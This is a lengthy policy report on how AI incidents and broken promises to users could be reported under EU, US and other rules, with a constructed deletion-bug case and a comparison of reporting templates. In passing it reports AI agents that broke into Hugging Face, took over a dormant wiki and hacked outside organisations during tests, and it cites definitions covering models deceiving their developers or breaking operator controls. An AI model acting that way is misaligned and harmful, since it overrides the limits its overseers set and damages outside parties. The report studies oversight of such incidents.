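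These figures also estimate how many users seem unwell, not how many ChatGPT has harmed or let down. Many of these users would have been ill anyway, and some may have received a good answer. The estimates are uncertain because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 healthy users, the false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, which is most of the published figure. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially. Gomez and colleagues still used the October figure in 2026, and they describe the companies' disclosures as snapshots rather than continuous monitoring.

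They propose borrowing a method from finance called tolerance-based monitoring. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud every month and doesn't treat each stolen card as a crisis. It compares its losses with a normal level and escalates if they exceed an agreed tolerance. For AI, Gomez and colleagues suggest three steps:

1. Companies and regulators agree on categories of harm, so that figures from different companies mean the same thing.
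2. Companies measure these harms continuously.
3. Somebody sets a tolerance for each category, and companies report a sudden spike, a sustained rise or a rate above a fixed limit.

Suppose the normal rate is 0.07% of users a week and the tolerance is a rise of one-fifth, to 0.084%. Among 800 million people, a rise of that size would mean 112,000 extra users a week. A company that checks 1 million random users each week would normally find about 700 cases, and 840 at the higher rate, a difference far too large to be chance. With a sample of 100,000, it would normally find 70. It would find 84 or more by chance alone in about one week in 20, so it would report two or three false alarms a year.

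A change in the measuring system could also look like a change in users. OpenAI says its future measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones because its tools keep developing. To deal with this, a company could run the old and new versions of its tools side by side for a few weeks.

The bigger problem is deciding what counts as normal. A company that starts with a terrible record gets a high baseline, and harm that stays at the same level never triggers a report. Gomez and colleagues worry that companies will effectively set their own baselines if nobody else does. A fixed upper limit and a comparison between companies would both help.

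This method also works poorly for broken promises. If the note-taking app has kept every recording since launch, its failure rate has always been 100%, so there is no abnormal change to report. Tolerances suit occasional mistakes, such as a wrong train time, but a company that has promised to delete every recording shouldn't be given a tolerance for keeping them.

### When companies don't look

Thresholds can give companies a reason not to look for failures. If a company has to report once it knows of 500 affected users, the easiest way to comply is to avoid finding the 500th. A competitor with better monitoring would find more failures, report more of them and look less safe. Gomez and colleagues call a related problem detection asymmetry. For most kinds of AI incident, the developer is almost the only one that can see the early signs, and it has the least reason to report them.

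The Claude bugs show how easily a company can miss a failure even when it has good reason to find it. Anthropic's own tests didn't pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the team identified the problems only after numerous complaints from users. The company then published the 30% figure, which was embarrassing and which nobody outside could have calculated. A less open company could have stopped at "a small percentage". (User complaints also prompted a later investigation, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces to three other changes.)

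Some existing laws answer this objection well. The American health-data rules in the Code of Federal Regulations treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew about it or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". What an employee knew, or should have known, generally counts as the organisation's own knowledge, so managers can't protect themselves by staying uninformed. The rules also treat an improper disclosure as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that someone has compromised the data.

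Under DORA, a bank that can't tell how many clients an incident affected must estimate the number using data from comparable periods. Repeated complaints from different clients, or media coverage, can also meet the threshold for damage to a firm's reputation, so a firm that ignores its own records may still meet that threshold.

A regulator could go further and apply the threshold to the highest number of people consistent with the company's evidence, instead of the number it has found. For a chatbot with 800 million users, the rule of three gives these upper limits when a random sample contains no failures:

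| Users checked | People who could still be affected |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 million |
| 100,000 | 24,000 |
| 10 million | 240 |

Under a 500-person threshold, only the company that checked 10 million users could show that it was below the limit. This reverses the incentive, because a company can avoid a report by looking harder. Requiring this proof would be too demanding as a general rule, since a company could hardly prove that no conceivable failure had occurred. It would work better for a short list of specific promises, such as deleting recordings or not using private chats for training, because a company can often check these in its own system records without reading anyone's conversations.

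No threshold helps if the company doesn't know what to look for. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Many of these were presumably failures that nobody had thought to monitor for. "Reasonable diligence" should therefore include reading complaints and following up the ones that don't fit a known category, even if only one customer has complained.

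## Which broken expectations must be reported under current AI laws?

Current AI laws require companies to report very few broken expectations. Most of these laws require a report only when someone dies or is injured, or when the damage is enormous. The main exception is a clause in the EU's AI Act about infringements of fundamental rights law, which could cover a broken expectation that injures nobody. But the clause applies only to some systems, and the European Commission interprets it narrowly.

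| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Could a broken expectation with no injury qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The national authority where the incident occurred | 15 days, or 10 after a death, or 2 for critical infrastructure and widespread infringements | Yes, if it infringes a law that protects fundamental rights |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Yes, on the same ground, and perhaps as a cybersecurity breach |
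| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only if a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Developers of frontier models | State authorities | 72 hours | Essentially as in California |

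### What the EU calls a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction counts as serious if an AI system thereby causes, even indirectly, at least one of these outcomes:

- (a) a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
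- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "serious" does not appear in (c), but the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident requires the violation of rights to be serious too.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that might hide the causes. If the report concerns fundamental rights, the authority informs the public bodies that enforce those rights.

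All this applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides who gets credit. A note-taking app or a coding assistant isn't normally high-risk, so Article 73 wouldn't require a report about the secretly stored recordings or the rewritten folder, however many users were affected.

### Unexpected behaviour and planned behaviour

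The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines malfunction much like an expectation test would. A system malfunctions if it doesn't perform as intended or falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. The guidance includes "unexpected system behaviour" as an example. But no one has to report a malfunction unless it leads to one of the four outcomes.

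The draft also describes an incident as a deviation that nobody planned or programmed, which could exclude promises that a firm breaks by design. Suppose a recruitment firm tells 40,000 applicants that its CV-sorting software will delete their details when a vacancy closes, but has built the software to keep them. Because the software works as the firm intended, the firm could argue that there was neither an incident nor a malfunction, even if it had broken data protection law.

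The draft doesn't follow its own description consistently. One of its examples of a reportable case is a lending model that uses postcodes and ends up rejecting applicants from minority neighbourhoods, although somebody presumably chose to include the postcodes. A regulator could therefore answer that the infringement is reportable even though the firm planned the storage.

### How to show an infringement of rights

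The recruitment firm's regulator would have to establish several things:

1. The system is high-risk, which CV-sorting software generally is.
2. EU law imposes an obligation intended to protect a fundamental right. Data protection law does.
3. Somebody infringed that obligation, for example by keeping personal data for longer than necessary.
4. An incident or malfunction of the AI system led to the infringement, directly or indirectly.
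5. The infringement significantly interfered with people's rights on a large scale.

The clause can apply even if no applicant lost a job or knows about the storage. It is therefore much easier to satisfy than the American standing rules, under which most of the people in *TransUnion* had no injury.

The fifth requirement comes from the draft guidance, not from the Act. The Commission argues that Article 73 covers only serious incidents, and that without a filter authorities would receive reports that call for no action. The requirement is sensible policy, but it adds a limit to (c) that the legislators left out, and a court might not accept it. The draft gives no number for "large scale". Under this reading, a firm that misused one applicant's data would probably have nothing to report, although the applicant could still complain under the GDPR.

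Most of the draft's examples involve discrimination, such as a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender. In one about privacy, an insurer's tool infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises premiums without consent. Few people buying medicine would expect this use of their data, but it also costs them money, so the example doesn't show whether the unexpected use alone would require a report.

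Critics say the definition is hard to apply. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many of its terms are undefined or vague, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* asks how anyone can assess the threshold for "serious" uniformly. The rights clause seems especially difficult because the provider has to judge whether it broke the law, and it has an obvious reason to conclude that it didn't. A hospital knows when a patient has died, but detecting discrimination by a ranking system may require statistics from thousands of applications, which the provider might not have because its customers do the hiring. Lawyers can argue for years about whether a difference in treatment was justified, while the provider has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it.

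Article 73 requires some providers to report only incidents that concern fundamental rights. This limit applies to providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU rules, as many banks and infrastructure operators do, and to medical devices.

Under the draft, breaking consumer law across Europe wouldn't be enough to trigger Article 73's two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement", because the infringement must also be a serious incident. Widespread infringements include breaches of EU laws protecting individuals' interests that harm people in several member states. A misleading promise about a chatbot could fit that description.

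### A draft, and some moving dates

The AI Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, with comments open until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). No final version seems to have replaced it. The draft's narrow reading of the rights clause is therefore good evidence of the Commission's view, but it isn't settled.

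A package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed some of the Act's deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys.

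Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its original start date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems has apparently begun, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. A provider could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to report on yet. If that argument fails, a provider that ignored the duty could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

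### The most powerful models

The duty for general-purpose models has no such gap. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities or reach could cause harm on a very large scale. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce it a year later. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that models on the market before the duty began generally have until August 2027 to comply.

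Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for a first report, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, quotes the code's statement that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing" and points out that the code mentions near misses three times, although the Act never does. Signatories don't have to report each near miss, but they must consider near misses when they identify risks, and near misses can oblige them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model.

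A company that trained its chatbot on the conversations of people who had opted out would be a good test of Article 55. It would have broken an explicit promise to perhaps millions of people, and could well have infringed data protection law, even if nobody was injured or lost money. The link to the AI is also much stronger than for the note-taking app, because training on the chats changes the model itself. The draft guidance expressly does not cover Article 55, so the company couldn't simply cite the guidance's narrow reading of the rights clause. It could still argue that there was no "incident" because it had planned the training.

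### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI told the AI Office that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Lawyers and commentators still disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report this.

One argument against a duty to report the break-in is that it didn't lead to death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property, the four outcomes listed in the definition. For this reason, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), written for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, says the definition arguably doesn't cover the break-in.

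Another argument is that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), bases this argument on three definitions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. If a company has never released a model commercially, its duty to report may not have started. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers are making this argument about the current inquiry.

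Article 55 gives some support to the opposing view, that incidents in the laboratory must be reported. It requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of their models, which suggests that the law covers some of what happens in the laboratory. But this wording is part of the duty to assess risks, not the duty to report incidents, so it is only weak evidence. The research exemption would also be a poor defence if the model was already on sale when the company tested it.

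Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models also support reporting, because they count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding. A company could argue that the Commission has no power to add a fifth outcome to the four listed in Article 3(49). The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI *systems*, while Article 55 covers *models*, so someone has to explain how the definition applies to models.

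The question matters less for OpenAI because it had signed the code of practice, which treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable. A company that hadn't signed would have a better case for not reporting one.

OpenAI's other decisions suggest that companies don't know where the threshold is either. It filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, though Hennis, who writes for a compliance training firm, finds it hard to fit that episode into any of the four categories. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI submitted no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv also says the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

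The AI Office's inquiry may settle some of this. The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic in July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin adds that both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The first requests to leading developers asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

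By 24 November, the Commission had gone back to both companies to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission was still gathering information and had not ruled on whether the Hugging Face report was compulsory.

### The American state laws

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues quote its four definitions in full:

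- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test designed to bring it out, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

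Only the last definition can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it covers a broken expectation of the developer's, not users'. If a model lies to 10 million customers about what it did with their files, the law requires no report unless one of the other definitions applies.

The definitions also fit the 2026 break-ins badly. The first covers someone gaining access to a model's weights, whereas a model broke into Hugging Face. The third seems more relevant, since OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. Fischer and Presta concluded on 30 November 2026 that no breakout had clearly met the state definitions.

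New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. According to Fischer and Presta, their laws use essentially the same definition of an incident as California's, so they won't require many more reports. A chatbot breaking a promise to a customer still won't be covered.

### Washington's demand for disclosure

No federal law clearly requires AI companies to report these events, as Fischer and Presta point out. The White House has instead made demands and published advice. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October 2026, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately report any incident involving their models and act fast to repair the damage.

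According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents.

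These practices define a "super intelligence control incident" ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). It occurs when an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the rules or controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker directed the agent's actions, for example through hidden instructions in a document, those actions don't count as the primary cause of a control incident.

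This does not require harm, a requirement that excludes most broken expectations elsewhere. An agent's rewriting of a folder its operator had put off limits could qualify even if the agent then restores every file, provided the action is significant. The practices also define near misses as events that create a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and set up channels for reporting both control incidents and near misses.

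But like SB 53's deception clause, the definition protects the people running the system. The practices mainly address people who train or evaluate agents, not an ordinary customer using a coding assistant. A company that breaks its own promise to delete recordings hasn't lost control of anything. Companies can also ignore the advice, at least until Michael's process produces a binding requirement.

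### Duties outside AI law

Data protection and security laws fill some of these gaps. The GDPR's breach notification rules can apply whether or not a system is high-risk, but only if there has been a breach of security. The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, requires operators of essential and important services to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems during a developer's test, the hospital may have to report it within a day, even if it is unclear whether Article 55 covers the test.

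Consumer law covers more kinds of broken expectation but generally doesn't make companies report them. The FTC can act against a provider that advertises its best model and quietly uses a cheaper one. But the provider has no general duty to tell the agency about the switch, so someone else has to notice it first.

In the US, the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires companies to report some broken privacy expectations. It covers many health apps and similar services that fall outside HIPAA, and it treats a company's own unauthorised disclosure of health data as a breach, even if no hacker was involved. In 2023, the FTC accused the drug discount service GoodRx of sharing users' health information with advertisers despite promising not to, and of failing to notify those users. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million without admitting wrongdoing.

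If a note-taking app counted as a personal health record under this rule, its maker might have to notify the FTC and any patients whose recorded appointments it had passed to a contractor without their authorisation. If the company only kept the recordings on its own server after promising to delete them, it probably wouldn't have to notify anyone, because it wouldn't have disclosed the recordings.

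## How could a reporting regime record broken expectations?

A reporting regime could record each fact about a broken expectation separately, instead of recording only whether an incident occurred. The published templates already have most of the necessary fields, but they lack fields for what the company had promised and whether the people affected had agreed to a test. Adding these would be easy, but it is harder to stop companies from getting around the rules and to check a privacy promise without storing more private data.

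### A constructed case

In this invented case, an AI assistant has 5 million weekly users, and its maker promises on the settings page that deleted chats no longer affect the assistant's answers. A bug breaks this promise for 0.4% of users, or 20,000 people, for nine days. Sixty of them are the company's paid testers, and 35 of the others complain. One of the 35 is a woman who had deleted her chats about being pregnant. When her brother borrows her tablet to find a dinner recipe, the assistant suggests one that is safe for the baby.

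Editors, courts, engineers and regulators would probably reach very different conclusions:

| Rule | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident | The assistant exposed a pregnancy. The other cases look like ordinary friction |
| OECD's monitor | Incident, if journalists cover it | Misusing deleted data may violate a right, but the monitor relies on news |
| AIAAIC Repository | Probably an incident, once public | Potential harm is enough |
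| Standing in US federal courts | Only the pregnant woman | No outsider learned anything about the other users |
| GDPR compensation | Anyone who proves an infringement and damage | Distress or loss of control can count, but most users noticed nothing |
| FTC deception test | Probably deceptive | The promise was explicit, and nobody has to prove a further loss |
| *Katz*, EU product liability and Article 50 | No | There was no government search or listed type of damage, and users knew it was AI |
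| CVSS | 0.0 or no score | There was no attacker |
| Microsoft's severity classification | Probably no rating | No attacker reached another user's data |
| Flaw disclosure | Flaw, if the documentation includes the promise | The assistant contradicted it thousands of times |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No report | A general assistant isn't normally high-risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably no report | It covers only the most powerful models, and the bug may lie outside the model |
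| GDPR breach notification | Arguable | The brother's discovery may be an unauthorised disclosure, but the company could deny any breach of security |
| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | No report | Nobody was hurt, and the model didn't deceive its developer |
| US health-data rules and DORA | Probably no report | The assistant is neither a health service nor a bank |
| US practices on control incidents | Not a control incident | No agent broke its operator's limits |

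Several of these verdicts depend on the brother having borrowed the tablet. If he hadn't, the company would still have broken the same promise to the same people. But the AI Incident Database would probably have no incident to list, nobody could easily sue in a US federal court, and it would be much harder to argue that the company had to notify a regulator.

The size of the failure also doesn't settle whether it counts as an incident, because it would meet some existing thresholds for the number of people affected (20,000) but fall short of others for the share of users affected (0.4%).

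Complaints would give a poor picture of the bug, since only about one in 570 of the ordinary users affected complained. If all 60 testers also filed reports, they would account for 63% of the reports but only 0.3% of the people affected.

### One answer or five fields

A regime with a single yes-or-no definition must either count a bug that broke a user's expectation as an incident or leave it out. Leaving it out means engineers at other companies have no record to learn from, while counting it gives the bug the same weight in the incident total as a fatal car crash.

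A record with separate fields would keep more of the facts:

| Field | Entry for the deletion bug |
|---|---|
| Source of the expectation | An explicit promise, with the exact wording of the settings page |
| Consent | 60 paid testers had agreed to encounter faults, and 19,940 other users had not |
| Number affected | 20,000 of 5 million weekly users, over nine days |
| Further loss | One private matter revealed to a relative |
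| Confidence | The promise is known, the number is an estimate, and any other losses are unknown |

People with different purposes could use the same record. A database editor could look for further loss, FTC staff could start with the promise, and a researcher could leave out the testers. The record would also stay useful if a definition changed. If the OECD later decided to count near harm as an incident, someone could reclassify the old cases, which would be impossible if the regime had kept no record of the cases it rejected.

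Even with separate fields, a company still has to decide whether to file a record. But the rule for when to file can be much simpler than a definition of harm. For example, a regulator could list a few explicit promises, such as deleting data on request, and require a record whenever a company breaks one made to someone who hadn't agreed to a test. The company wouldn't first have to decide whether it had infringed a fundamental right.

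The extra fields make each record slower to complete, and two people may fill in the same field differently, especially if the expectation comes from a product's design rather than a written promise. They also make it harder to count how many incidents happened last year. Anyone who wants a total has to choose a cut-off, although other people can then see that cut-off and try a different one.

### What the published templates would record

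The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 fields, of which seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible fields from four existing sources. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others they thought provided essential details.

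Someone reporting the deletion bug could describe it fully in the free text, but would have trouble with the compulsory fields. The options for severity run from "hazard" to "disaster", so the reporter has to decide whether harm occurred or choose "other". The options for type of harm include human or fundamental rights, but not a broken promise. The field for the number of people affected is optional and appears under "quantification of harm", which could discourage a reporter who isn't sure there was any harm.

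Submitters can identify themselves as users, affected people or employees of the developer, among other things, but not as testers. The OECD's 29 fields also include no questions about testing like those CSET's annotators answer for the AI Incident Database, which was one of the OECD's four sources.

The template by Sidhu and colleagues is a better starting point because it allows for uncertainty. It has separate fields for the number of users and non-users affected, and the reporter marks each figure as known, estimated or unknown. A company could first report a rough figure, then send a follow-up under the same incident number once its engineers had checked it. The non-user field would suit test runs that reach outside organisations.

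Sidhu and colleagues' template also has fields for a system's intended and actual use, but the options for intended use are broad categories such as "conversational AI" and "medical diagnosis". They wouldn't show that the company had promised to stop using deleted chats. The template has no field for consent. It also requires reporters to give their full name, which could deter an employee who fears for her job.

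Both templates could record broken expectations with small changes. They would need a field for the promise or other source of the expectation, a field for how many affected people had agreed to the test, and an option to report that no further harm is known.

### Learning from mistakes or punishing them

A well-designed form is useful only if people fill it in. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compare nine American industries, including aviation, rail and healthcare. They explain that a reporting system can help people learn from mistakes or hold companies accountable, but few do both. People are less willing to report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit reports if courts couldn't order the reports to be disclosed.

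Compulsory reporting in these industries generally covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, so most broken expectations would need a voluntary channel. Wei and Heim also found that most safety reporting systems do not cover rights violations, perhaps because people rather than machines used to cause most of them.

Aviation has the best-known voluntary system. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA mostly can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

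But when the American railways copied this model, also with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that the model would transfer easily to AI, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The FAA also runs some of its other voluntary programmes with trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

Aviation also benefits because many people can report the same event. The longer version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's records, with at least ten other reporting systems contributing. However, pilots often notice a bird strike, while few users would notice that a recipe suggestion drew on a chat they had deleted.

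*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes Indian guidelines under which reporting to a national AI incident database would carry no threat of penalty. India is the only country in the paper's sample to leave out penalties on purpose. A separate proposal for India's financial sector recommends tolerance towards firms that disclose problems promptly and in good faith.

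*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes extending the legal duty to report under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. This would cover many less serious cases, but it might still miss most of the deletion bug's effects, because someone would first have to accept that those effects counted as an incident.

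There is some evidence that compulsory reporting changes how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a study that found identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average when companies had to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. A sensible compromise would be to require a report when a company breaks a promise on a short list, while a body that can't fine companies collects voluntary reports of everything else.

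### What companies tell investors

Companies already disclose some AI risks without an incident reporting law. American securities rules require companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. These disclosures show which risks companies tend to mention when the test is importance to investors rather than users.

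*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these disclosures with recorded AI incidents, using 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a human's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

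For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had disclosed that type of risk:

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The results varied with the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false information from a chatbot, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Privacy was in a middle group, in which companies never disclosed the type of risk for 55–64% of incidents. For the group as a whole, this share fell from 76% for incidents before 2024 to 30% for those since.

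Allmendinger and colleagues think money probably explains which risks companies disclose. A crash caused by driver-assistance software can lead to recalls and lawsuits, so Tesla had disclosed the type of risk beforehand for 93% of its incidents. Disinformation harms the public but rarely gives one person a claim against the company. But the researchers observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them, so they can't rule out that companies kept quiet about some expensive harms.

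Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. When a company had already disclosed the type of risk, it usually left the passage unchanged in its next filing or made edits that added nothing about that risk.

These figures probably make the companies look better than they should, because a general warning about privacy counts as a match for any privacy incident. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, and it could include only incidents that a public database had recorded.

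Investor disclosure is a poor substitute for incident reporting. A nine-day bug that affected 0.4% of an assistant's users would hardly matter to a shareholder, unless it led to a large fine or drove away many customers.

### How companies could get around the rules

The American rules on medical devices hold manufacturers to their own claims. *Descriptive analysis of postmarket surveillance data for hip implants* gives the official definition of a malfunction as a device's failure to perform as intended or to meet its performance specifications, which include every claim on the label. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again.

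As with flaw disclosure, this gives a company a reason to claim less. After the deletion bug, the assistant's maker could change its settings page to say it "aims to limit" the use of deleted chats. A similar bug would then break no clear promise. A record that includes the exact wording would at least show the change, and a reviewer could still consider what a reasonable user would expect from a button marked "Delete". The company might also lose customers over a weaker promise, if they read it and a competitor offers something better.

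Vague rules cause similar trouble. When American car safety regulators didn't make clear which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers gave confusing answers and denied that the problems concerned safety. According to Wei and Heim, one manufacturer later recalled cars for the problem the regulators had identified.

An exemption for testing would tempt companies to call ordinary use a test. The assistant's maker could label its memory feature "beta" and say in its terms that every user is a tester. The exemption would then cover all 20,000 people. Wei and Heim describe a comparable loophole in state data-breach laws, which exempted encrypted data. Companies didn't report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

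The consent field should therefore record what people agreed to and how, not just whether the company called them testers. The 60 paid testers knew their job was to find faults, but someone who clicked past the word "beta" had not agreed to let the assistant reveal her pregnancy.

Companies can also avoid reports by keeping fewer records. Wei and Heim note that they may do this if they fear that plaintiffs will use the records in court. A confidence field could make the problem worse, because "unknown" is the easiest answer. A regulator could accept "unknown" in a first report, then require a follow-up that explains how the company tried to find out.

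The opposite danger is too many reports. If 1 in 10,000 of the assistant's weekly users reported a disappointment, the regulator would receive 500 reports a week about a single product. Wei and Heim warn that complaints about products could overwhelm a system meant for safety and rights. Reports of harmless events can still be useful, because hospitals, for example, can learn from near misses before somebody gets hurt. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

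Requiring one report per fault, rather than one per person, would help. The deletion bug would then produce one record covering 20,000 people. Companies could also report minor faults in batches.

Even a large collection of reports can be hard to use if the categories are poor. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about devices that use AI. Reporters must classify each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and 91% of the reports were classified as malfunctions. Only two were classified as deaths. Both involved a blood glucose monitor, and according to the written descriptions neither death was related to the device, so counting reports by category alone would wrongly attribute two deaths to it.

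The FDA's database also doesn't record how often people use each device. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of heart catheters, notes that nobody can therefore calculate the risk per procedure from these reports. Many problems also go unreported, and a product may look worse partly because its manufacturer reports more. An AI incident record should include the total number of users to help people estimate risk.

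### The privacy cost of keeping logs

Investigators need detailed records to find out why an AI system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep complete logs by default, including users' prompts, the model's reasoning and its answers. Developers would remove sensitive details from incident reports but could show investigators the full logs if a case needed further work. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping all logs for a limited period at first, and longer where failures are more likely or more serious.

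A broken promise about deletion is hard to investigate. To find out whether a deleted chat had influenced an answer, an investigator would ideally compare the chat with the answer, but the company should no longer have the chat. If the company kept a copy of every deleted chat in case the deletion failed, it could investigate a fault that affected 20,000 users, but it could also break its promise to all 5 million.

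The right storage period is also hard to choose. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days. If the assistant's maker did the same, it would delete its logs from the first day of the bug about three weeks after the bug ended. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even this may be too short to investigate an attack that develops slowly. Longer storage would help investigators, but it would also expose more data in a breach.

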